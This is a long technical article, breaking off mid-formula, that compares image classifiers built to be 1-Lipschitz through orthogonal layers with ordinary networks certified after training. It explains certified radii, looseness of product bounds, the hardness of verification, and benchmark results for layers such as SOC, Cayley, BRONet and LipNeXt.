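# Lipschitz networks with exact layerwise bounds versus ordinary networks certified after training

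## What is being compared and how a certificate works

An image classifier computes a score for each class from the pixel values of a picture and predicts the class with the highest score. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result. The most common is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

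Around 2013 two research groups independently found that a tiny, well-chosen change to an image, often invisible to people, can flip such a network's prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the next decade as a run of defences that worked against known attacks and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the prediction for a given image, so a stronger attack within that size can't succeed either. The size is usually either the ℓ2 norm of the change (its Euclidean length) or the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single pixel value).

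Two approaches produce such proofs. The first builds every layer so that it cannot stretch distances by more than a known factor, usually 1, whatever values the weights take. The layers are also designed so that the product of these factors is equal or close to the most the whole network can stretch distances. A certificate for such a by-construction network takes only the forward pass that produces the prediction. The second approach, post-hoc certification, takes an ordinary network with no built-in limit and runs a separate algorithm on it after training. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, belongs to neither approach, and its certificates hold only with high probability.

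### From the margin to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It is the largest factor by which F can stretch a distance. For a linear map in the ℓ2 norm it equals the spectral norm of the matrix, which is the matrix's largest singular value. For the ReLU it is 1.

The margin at an input is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance r. The vector of scores then moves by at most L·r. The worst case for the prediction is that the whole movement goes into lowering the top score and raising a rival by the same amount. A vector of length L·r whose two nonzero entries are equal and opposite has entries of size L·r/√2, so the lead shrinks by 2·L·r/√2 = √2·L·r. As long as this is less than the margin,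 the prediction stands:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the result in this form. For networks that end in a linear layer, they also gave a slightly sharper version that replaces √2 times that layer's norm with the distance between the weight vectors of the two competing classes. For ℓ∞ changes, with L measured in that norm, the factor √2 becomes 2, because both scores can then move by the full L·r.

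With a margin of 0.4 and L = 1, the radius is 0.4/1.414 ≈ 0.283. On images with pixel values between 0 and 1, this is about 72/255. An attacker limited to this radius could change one pixel value by 72 of the 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by about 1.3 steps each. With the same margin and L = 10, the radius falls to about 7/255.

A large margin therefore does not guarantee a large certified radius. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

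A certificate proves only that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of an image, so a misclassified image can have one too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a fixed radius.

### The product bound

The formula needs L, or at least an upper bound on it, and for a deep network nobody can read L off the weights. The cheapest bound comes from composition. If f stretches distances by at most L₁ and g by at most L₂, then

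‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖.

Applied to each layer in turn, this rule bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network by the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices, with each ReLU contributing a factor of 1. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) credits the first bound of this kind to the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Similar rules cover other ways of connecting layers. For example, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that when a network adds the outputs of two functions, their constants add. The bound depends only on the weights, so it can be computed once and used for every image.

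The trouble is how much the product can overstate. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x),

with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Its first weight matrix is the column (3, 2), with norm √13, and its second is the row (1, −1), with norm √2. The product bound is √26 ≈ 5.10. But for positive x the function equals 3x − 2x = x, and for negative x it is zero, so the true constant is 1.

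The product bound misses the cancellation between the two neurons because the norm of a matrix doesn't account for what the next matrix does with its output. For positive x, the first layer's output points in the direction (3, 2), while the second layer is most sensitive in the direction (1, −1). The cosine of the angle between these directions is 1/√26, so the product bound is √26 times too large. Scaman and Virmaux show that the product is exact only if each activation layer maps the most-stretched output direction of one matrix onto the most sensitive input direction of the next. In an idealized case, with random directions and one dominant singular value per matrix, they find that each activation layer makes the bound looser by a factor of about π. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the bound is about 100 times too large.

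Cancellation is not the only cause. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an example with a dead neuron, one that outputs zero for every input:

ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)).

The inner ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the outer one never receives a positive number, and the function is zero everywhere. Its true constant is 0, but its product bound is 1000 × 1000 = 10⁶. The same paper shows that the bound depends on how the network is written. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so ReLU(3000x)/1000 is the same function as ReLU(3x). Making this substitution in the first example leaves every output unchanged but raises the product bound from 5.10 to about 3,000. For trained networks, Kuang and colleagues cite reports that the bound is loose by a factor of 10² to more than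 10²⁰.

### Three gaps

A certified radius can fall short of the true one for three separate reasons, and a loose product bound is only one of them. The small network above shows all three at a single input. Suppose it classifies x as "high" when f(x) exceeds 1 and as "low" otherwise. At x = −2 the score is 0, one unit below the threshold. Because there is a single score and a fixed threshold, the √2 drops out and the radius is 1 divided by the constant.

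| What the certificate uses | Value | Certified radius at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 5.10 | 0.20 |
| True global Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 0 up to distance 2, then 1 | 2 |
| True distance to the decision boundary | – | 3 |

The increase from 0.20 to 1 comes from replacing the product bound with the true global constant. The increase from 1 to 2 comes from replacing the global constant, which covers all inputs, with the local constant, which covers only a region around the given input. Here the function is flat from that input to x = 0. The gap from 2 to 3 remains even when the local constant is known exactly, because a Lipschitz certificate is calculated as if the score climbed at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary, and this score climbs only over the final third of the distance.

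Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the same three ratios on a small convolutional network. After normal training they were 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82, so almost all of the looseness came from the product bound. They estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they could find, which can only understate the constants, so 39.9 may be too high. They then retrained the network with their own method, which adds √2·c·L to every wrong class's score during training to encourage certified radii above c. The ratios fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is more than the median size of the successful attacks on the normally trained network, 0.97. This was one small network, but the result explains why the by-construction approach is plausible. Taking the product bound into account during training can make it quite tight, when it would otherwise be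 too loose to be useful.

By-construction networks are designed to reduce the gap between the product bound and the global constant, for example with orthogonal layers, which preserve lengths. They don't compute local constants. They can still bring the certified radius somewhat closer to the true distance to the boundary because, as Brau and colleagues note for the two-class case, a smooth score whose gradient has length exactly 1 around the boundary equals the distance to the boundary at nearby points.

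Among post-hoc methods, semidefinite programming searches for a smaller global Lipschitz bound on the trained network. Mixed-integer programming and local Lipschitz estimates also address the gap between global and local constants. Bound propagation usually does without Lipschitz constants and bounds the scores directly over the whole region of allowed changes. Its simplest version tracks an interval for each neuron. For inputs within r of −2, with r above 2, the largest possible x is r − 2, so ReLU(3x) is at most 3(r − 2) and ReLU(2x) is at least 0. The score therefore stays at or below 1 up to r ≈ 2.33, already a larger radius than the local constant could certify.

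### Complete and incomplete verification

Interval arithmetic, a typical incomplete method, still does not reach 3 in that example. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the standard definitions. A verifier is sound if everything it declares true is true, and complete if it also proves every true property. When an incomplete verifier fails to find a proof, the answer is "unknown", because the network may be vulnerable at that input or the bound may be too loose. The margin certificate is also incomplete, so a margin below √2·L·r is not evidence of an attack.

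Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one. At r = 2.5 the intervals for the small network give a maximum score of 1.5, above the threshold, so the result is "unknown". Splitting the problem by the sign of x gives two cases. Where x is negative, both ReLUs are off and the score is 0. Where x is positive, both are on, and the score is the linear function 3x − 2x = x, which is at most 0.5. Both cases lie below the threshold, which completes the proof. Larger networks need more splits, and the verifier bounds each subproblem with a fast method and splits again only where that method fails.

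A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every problem only if it has unlimited time. The annual competition for these tools sets time limits, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe its rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The problems in one benchmark may take at most six hours in total, which is an average of 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. In a count of certified accuracy, an image on which the verifier runs out of time is uncertified, even if the network is robust on it.

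Rounding can make certificates from either approach wrong, because the theorems behind them assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits the difference between a full-precision model and its deployed version to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of. Lipschitz certificates can also be wrong because the usual iterative method for spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration by Tobler, Syeda and Murray in which a flawed certifier reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

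### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU is either on or off, and once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their solver still proved several properties of these networks, because it never had to consider the on and off cases separately for most of the ReLUs. They also argued that no method can be fast on every network unless a large class of famously hard problems can also be solved quickly.

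Their argument translates 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of logic, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold. Every variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the negation of x is 1 − x. The clause "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up its n clauses. An input that brings the total to n exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast complete verifier would be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

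The original proof that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete had two flaws. Inputs to a network can take any value between 0 and 1, and the neurons added to restrict them to 0 or 1 also allowed 0.5. Two ReLUs that compute |x − ½|, with the result required to be ½, allow only 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired both flaws in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and confirmed that the problem is NP-complete. They also showed that it is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

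Computing the Lipschitz constant instead of checking individual inputs does not avoid the computational difficulty. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact ℓ2 constant is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, under standard assumptions, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tight estimate either. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, show that the decision problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer whose outputs all enter the sum with weight +1, so no neuron is subtracted from another. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that plain enumeration of a network's linear pieces is close to the best possible worst-case method, assuming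 the common conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The exponent in the running time of enumeration grows with the number of input values, and even a small colour image has thousands.

These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. But they explain why the field has these two approaches. Post-hoc methods must either accept loose bounds or risk exponential running time, while by-construction methods use only networks for which a good bound is known in advance.

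### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison has to use the same norm for both networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their network with one of the same architecture that Kolter and Wong had trained for ℓ∞ robustness, and each method gave a much larger certified radius than the other in the norm for which it was designed. Tsuzuku and colleagues' median ℓ2 radius of 1.02 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.036, because a change spread evenly over all 784 pixels has an ℓ2 norm 28 times its largest entry. Kolter and Wong had certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples, which guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1.

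The comparison must also use the same radius and test images for both networks. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, and some verifiers are so slow that researchers run them on only part of a test set.

Each certified accuracy should come with an attack upper bound, which is the share of images that stay correct under a strong attack. The network's true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. A large gap may mean that the certifier is loose or the attack is weak, but a better certifier can gain little on a network where the figures are already close. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that attacks are heuristics and can miss adversarial inputs. They also warn that training for certified accuracy usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and that most papers report only one point on that trade-off.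 When they tuned several training methods with equal care across the whole trade-off, they found that many earlier results were undertuned and that recent progress looked smaller than the original papers had suggested.

The hardest part of comparing the two approaches fairly is that they usually certify different networks. If a network that is Lipschitz by construction reaches 60% certified accuracy and an ordinary one reaches 50%, the ten-point gap could come from differences in architecture, training or certifier. Running several certifiers on the same weights isolates the tightness of their bounds, but it does not show which approach produces the better classifier, since each network may have been trained to suit one certifier.

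## Orthogonal layers that make the product bound exact

Dividing every weight matrix of a ReLU network by its spectral norm is enough to give a product bound of 1. The resulting certificates are valid, but the network's actual Lipschitz constant may be much less than 1, and the certified radii are then needlessly small.

### Why a spectral norm of 1 is not enough

The absolute value function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. An ordinary network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using the column (1, −1) as its first weight matrix and the row (1, 1) as its second. Both have norm √2. Dividing each matrix by its norm lowers the product bound from 2 to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2, whose true constant is ½.

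A cleverer arrangement of ReLU layers does not help. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that no network with spectral norms of at most 1 can represent |x| if its activation acts on one number at a time, never decreases and has slope at most 1. Suppose such a network has one output f, and its gradient has length 1 at almost every input, as the gradient of |x| does. By the chain rule,

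∇f = w · D · J,

where w is the last row of weights, D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes (1 for a ReLU that is on, 0 for one that is off) and J is the derivative of everything before. None of the three factors can increase a length, so the result has length 1 only if w and wD both do. Therefore

‖w‖² − ‖wD‖² = Σ wᵢ² (1 − dᵢ²) = 0.

No term in the sum is negative, so every neuron has weight 0 or slope 1. Any ReLU that affects the output is therefore active for almost every input and passes its input through unchanged. The last two layers then merge into one linear layer, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer. The whole network is therefore linear, so it cannot represent |x|.

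A useful classifier does not need a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so the theorem does not show how much this matters in practice. Anil and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with orthogonal weights and an overall Lipschitz limit of 10. The ReLU network reached a Lipschitz constant of only about 8. In the worst case, about 10% of its neurons were active for all the training data and so added no nonlinearity. The effect was larger in an artificial test where the best possible 1-Lipschitz function, a cone in many dimensions, scores exactly 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.49.

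### Sorting activations

The GroupSort activation avoids this problem by reordering numbers instead of setting some of them to zero. It divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Unless two numbers in a group are tied, a small enough change in the input leaves their order the same, so GroupSort acts locally as a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every vector.

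MaxMin recovers the absolute value with weights of norm 1. The column (1, −1)/√2 turns x into (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the row (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. On the cone test above, MaxMin scored 0.88 and sorting the whole layer scored 1.00. But full sorting is often harder to train, and MaxMin became the common choice.

Anil and colleagues proved that such networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if their weights are instead limited in the ℓ∞ norm, but left the case of spectral norms open. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves the same property for a family of residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025) proves that MaxMin also has a theoretical shortcoming and proposes an activation without it. The new activation barely improved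 robust classifiers, which suggests that the activation is no longer the main obstacle.

### Why the bound becomes exact

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. It preserves length, because ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖². In a network of L such matrices with GroupSort between them, the derivative at almost every input is

J = W_L P_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ P₁ W₁,

where each P is a permutation matrix. Every factor preserves length, so ‖Jv‖ = ‖v‖ for every direction v. A network's Lipschitz constant is at least the norm of its derivative at any point, which here is 1. The product bound says that it is at most 1, so it is exactly 1.

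Orthogonal matrices also meet Scaman and Virmaux's alignment condition for an exact product, because they stretch all directions equally and so the activation layers don't need to line up any particular directions. The transpose of J preserves length too, which helps training by keeping error signals from fading or exploding as they travel backwards through the network.

### What breaks norm preservation

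An image classifier has thousands of inputs and perhaps ten outputs, so its layers cannot all be square. A matrix with more rows than columns preserves the length of every vector if its columns are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1). A matrix with fewer rows than columns must send some directions to zero, so it cannot preserve every length, and the best it can have is orthonormal rows.

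If only the final classifier is of this kind, the bound used in the certificate is still exact. The gradients of the ten scores are then orthonormal at almost every input, so the difference between any two scores has a gradient of length exactly √2, the rate that the margin formula assumes. The product bound can be loose when a network first widens and then narrows. For example, the column (1, 0) followed by the row (0, 1) gives zero for every input, although each has norm 1 and the product bound is therefore 1. Convolutional networks often go from three colour channels to dozens or hundreds before they narrow to a few scores.

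Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, checked their layers on random inputs. Layers that kept or increased the number of channels preserved length to within one part in 100,000, while layers that reduced the number shrank some vectors.

Pooling, which summarizes a small patch of the image in one number, can also lose length. Averaging 2 × 2 patches and doubling the result has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it preserves length only when the four numbers are equal. Many orthogonal networks instead move the four numbers into four separate channels, which loses nothing. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, BRONet replaces each patch with its Euclidean length,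 so the output has the same length as the input.

Zero padding causes a smaller loss of length. Many orthogonal convolutions treat the image's left and right edges as joined. To reduce this effect, Lai and colleagues surround the image with zeros and usually crop the result, which discards whatever has spread into the border. Residual connections can also reduce length. Trockman and Kolter use a weighted average of a layer's input and output, which partly cancel if they point in opposite directions.

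None of these operations can increase distances, so the certificates remain valid. Because of them, though, the Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 only in the idealized network and roughly 1 in a real one. Trockman and Kolter estimated local Lipschitz constants of about 0.74 for a trained network with an upper bound of 1.

### Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training

Ordinary training adjusts each weight separately, and a single step would destroy orthogonality. The usual solution is to train an unconstrained matrix and compute an orthogonal one from it in every forward pass. Anil and colleagues used an iteration due to Björck and Bowie, whose simplest form is

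A ← ½ A (3I − AᵀA).

Each Björck iteration changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Training used two or three iterations per pass, with 15 or more at the end.

This works for a fully connected layer, but a convolution slides one small kernel of weights over the whole image. For 64 channels of 32 × 32 pixels, the equivalent matrix has 65,536 rows and columns, but a 3 × 3 kernel has only 36,864 weights. Making the kernel orthogonal does not guarantee that this matrix is orthogonal, because neighbouring patches overlap. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1)/√2 has length 1, but it multiplies a constant signal by √2 and reduces a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 to zero.

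The Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, splits the problem into smaller ones. A convolution that wraps around the image edges acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the channel values at that frequency by a small matrix. Because the transform preserves length, the convolution is orthogonal exactly when every small matrix is unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal. In the example, one matrix with 65,536 rows becomes 1,024 matrices with 64 rows each.

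### Cayley, SOC and block reflectors

Trockman and Kolter make each of these small matrices orthogonal with the Cayley transform. For real matrices, it starts from any square matrix B, forms A = B − Bᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), and computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The transpose of Q is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). These factors all commute, so they cancel in QᵀQ and leave I. The matrix I + A is always invertible, because the eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary and so I + A has no zero eigenvalue. The transform cannot produce a matrix with −1 as an eigenvalue. In two dimensions it gives every rotation except 180°, and no reflections. The main computation is one matrix inversion per frequency. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes a later extension by Pauli and colleagues to matrices with more rows than columns.

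Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, avoid both the inverse and the Fourier transform. Their layer, SOC, uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + ⋯,

which is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is its inverse. Subtracting from a kernel its own flipped copy, with input and output channels exchanged, makes the convolution skew-symmetric. The layer then applies this convolution repeatedly and adds up the results, each divided by its factorial.

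The sum must be truncated, and Singla and Feizi proved that the error after k terms is at most ‖A‖ᵏ/k!. They used 6 terms in training and 12 in evaluation. The largest norm they measured was just under 1.8, so with 12 terms the error is at most 1.8¹²/12! ≈ 0.0000024 per layer. Lai and colleagues object that truncation can push a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1. In evaluation, the excess over 20 layers is below 0.005%, which could invalidate certificates only for images that barely qualify. With 6 terms, the error bound is almost 5% per layer, so a certificate computed with the training settings would not be safe.

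SOC made deeper networks practical. The earlier BCOP layer, by Li and colleagues, assembles an orthogonal convolution from smaller ones. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, a 20-layer BCOP network had a certified accuracy of 52.1% and took 170 seconds per pass through the training data. The same network with SOC reached 61.9% and took 77 seconds. At 40 layers, certified accuracy was 38.9% with BCOP and 54.4% with SOC. However, SOC still needs repeated convolutions after training. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) can compute the exponential's kernel once and reuse it for every image, but the gain is limited because this kernel is larger than the original and standard convolution software is fastest with small kernels.

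BRONet's layer uses a block reflector. From a matrix V with more rows than columns, it computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of V, so P² = P. W = I − 2P is symmetric, and WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I. W reverses every vector in that space and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. If V has a single column, W is a mirror reflection. If V were square and invertible, W would always be −I and there would be nothing to learn, so Lai and colleagues give V at most half as many columns as rows. A single layer can represent only reflections of this kind, so it cannot represent a 90° rotation, for example. Lai and colleagues rely on depth to make up for this, and their experiments show no loss compared with other orthogonal layers.

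The inverse involves only the smaller dimension of V, and the formula needs no iteration. LOT, an earlier layer by Xu and colleagues, computes (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V with about ten steps of Newton's method at every frequency. Lai and colleagues found that LOT could lose orthogonality when training started from a common random initialization, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

The table gives the leading terms in the number of multiplications per training step for a batch of b images, each with s × s pixels and c channels, and a k × k kernel.

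| Layer | Applying the layer to the batch | Computing the orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | b s² c² k² | none |
| SOC, t convolutions | b s² c² k² t | c² k² t, to limit the norm |
| Cayley | b s² c² | s² c³ |
| LOT, t Newton steps | b s² c² | 4 s² c³ t |
| Block reflector, V with κc columns | b s² c² | s² c³ κ |

Doubling the number of channels multiplies the first operation count by four and, for the three Fourier-based layers, the second by eight. The operations in the second count run once per batch during training and are not needed afterwards, because a program can store the finished weights. These counts omit constant factors and how well each operation suits a graphics processor, so they are a poor guide to running times.

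### The 2024 comparison of layers

Papers that introduced new layers usually also changed the network size, training time or loss function, so their results were hard to compare. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, CVPR 2024) tested seven layers in the same convolutional network with MaxMin activations. BCOP, Cayley, SOC and LOT are orthogonal, while AOL, CPL and SLL guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 but may shrink distances.

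The authors trained networks of four sizes, from under 2 million to about 100 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 × 64 pixels) and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, here at 256 × 256 pixels). Each network trained for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, rather than for a fixed number of passes through the data. They measured accuracy, certified accuracy at 36/255, speed and memory use. They chose the learning rate and weight decay for each configuration from 16 two-hour runs with random settings.

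A fixed time budget puts slow layers at a large disadvantage because they complete fewer passes through the data. In two hours of training on CIFAR-10, the second-largest network completed 522 passes with CPL, 201 with SOC, 70 with Cayley and 11 with LOT. Prach's thesis contains the full results, and the table below shows the best certified accuracy, in percent, that each layer reached at any network size.

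| Layer | CIFAR-10, 2 h | 10 h | 24 h | Imagenette, 2 h | 10 h | 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 60.3 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 50.4 | 72.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 61.6 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 73.5 | 80.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 59.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 55.7 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| SLL | 59.8 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 74.3 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 57.9 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 75.8 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 57.9 | 59.9 | 61.5 | 15.6 | 71.3 | 80.1 |
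| Cayley | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 45.4 | 71.5 | 75.8 |

On CIFAR-10, CPL led after 2 hours and SOC led after 10 and 24. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where SOC reached 34.9% after 24 hours. LOT led on Tiny ImageNet at every time budget and reached 21.9%. CPL always led on Imagenette, where BCOP was last after 2 and 10 hours but second after 24. Some networks were clearly still improving when their time ran out, so the ranking shows which layers learn fastest on one processor but may not show which are best when fully trained. The longer runs also reused the settings from the two-hour runs, which may have favoured layers that learn quickly.

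Prach and colleagues recommended CPL overall, and SOC when computing resources are plentiful. CPL does not preserve norms, so its success is hard to reconcile with the theory. Prach and colleagues found no sign of fading gradients in the three non-orthogonal layers. The best layers all contain a skip connection or start close to the identity map. Trockman and Kolter had already suspected that controlling the Lipschitz constant matters more than orthogonality. In their tests, a layer that needs less computation and only limits the constant came within 1.7 points of Cayley's 59.2% certified accuracy.

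### Results since then

With more training and more data, the differences between layers have shrunk. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in one residual architecture and added 4 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images generated by a diffusion model. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for the block reflector. Cayley, which came last on CIFAR-10 after 24 hours of training in the earlier comparison, reached 77.7%. The architectures were not perfectly matched, because Lai and colleagues had to use fewer Cayley and LOT layers to stay within memory limits.

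The extra images mattered more than the choice of layer. Without them, the best BRONet reached 70.6%. This agrees with Prach's finding that the performance of current methods on the popular datasets depends largely on the amount of training data. On ImageNet, BRONet reached 37.6% without synthetic images, compared with 35.3% for the earlier LiResNet. Of this 2.3-point gain, 1.3 points came from a new loss function that stops rewarding margins that are already large, and 0.5 each came from norm-preserving pooling and the block reflector. Adding 2 million synthetic images raised BRONet's result to 40.7%. LipNeXt, a later by-construction network, also targets ImageNet.

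The comparison also depends on the radius. At a radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10, again without synthetic images, the best BRONet reached 43.0% certified accuracy. A large AOL network from 2022 reached 49.0%, but it was less accurate on unaltered images.

### An exact constant is not an exact distance

The gap between the certified radius and the true distance to the decision boundary can remain even if the score is as steep as the constant allows almost everywhere. Take a two-class network with one score, which predicts the first class when the score is positive, and let

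f(x) = 2 − | |x| − 1 |.

MaxMin layers with weights of norm 1 can represent this function, and its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at three points. At x = 0 the score is 1, so the certified radius is 1. But the score rises to 2 on both sides before falling to zero at x = 3 and x = −3, so the true distance to the decision boundary is 3.

A signed distance classifier has no such gap because its score is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Every two-class decision boundary has a signed distance function, and that function is always 1-Lipschitz. A Lipschitz limit of 1 therefore rules out no two-class decision rule, and in principle it allows perfect certificates.

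Norm preservation partly achieves this ideal. If f(x) is positive and the gradient varies continuously and has length 1 along the path of steepest descent from x, the score falls by one unit per unit of distance and reaches zero after a distance of f(x). The boundary is therefore at most f(x) away. By the Lipschitz bound it is also at least f(x) away, so the certificate is exact. In the example, x = 0 is at the bottom of a valley, so there is no downward path to follow. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues designed their unitary-gradient networks of 2023 to approximate signed distance classifiers, but orthogonal layers with MaxMin can still produce valleys like this one in the score.

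Orthonormal score gradients impose a further restriction when there are more than two classes. For any two classes other than the predicted one, the directions that increase the predicted class's margin over each one fastest are always 60° apart. The nearest boundaries with those two classes may well lie in opposite directions, and then the certificate cannot be exact for both. BRONet's final layer avoids this restriction by normalizing each class's weights separately and using a certificate specific to the pair of classes.

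Attacks can put an upper limit on how much certified accuracy is lost to this looseness. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, Trockman and Kolter's network had a certified accuracy of 59.2% and classified 65.1% of images correctly under the strong attack suite AutoAttack, so a perfect certifier could add at most about six points. Low accuracy on unaltered images is a bigger problem. This network reached 75.3%, while an ordinary 18-layer residual network in Singla and Feizi's experiments reached 95.1%. Replacing that residual network's convolutions with SOC, without limiting the whole network's Lipschitz constant, lowered its accuracy only to 94.2%, so orthogonal convolutions alone do not explain the difference.

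## LipNeXt and certification at ImageNet scale

Ordinary classifiers usually become more accurate as they grow, but by-construction networks have gained much less from size. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) report in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that LiResNet, a residual network trained with a penalty on its product bound, stopped improving at about a dozen blocks, though it still could not fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. They suspect that a little slack in each layer's bound compounds with depth. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, attribute the problem more to the amount of computation orthogonal layers require. Their design, which appeared at ICLR 2026, avoids most of that computation and scales to 2 billion parameters, compared with 86 million for BRONet on ImageNet.

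### Updates that stay orthogonal

Cayley, SOC and block reflectors all compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights in every forward pass. LipNeXt instead stores the orthogonal matrix X and uses an optimizer whose steps keep it orthogonal. In two dimensions, for example, the rotations form a circle. An ordinary gradient step would move X off the circle in a straight line, so LipNeXt's optimizer rotates X by a small angle instead.

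In general, let G be the gradient of the training loss with respect to X. The matrix XᵀG is the sum of a symmetric part, which would stretch or shrink vectors, and a skew-symmetric part,

A = ½ (XᵀG − GᵀX),

which only rotates them. The optimizer drops the first part and uses the second:

X ← X · exp(−ηA),

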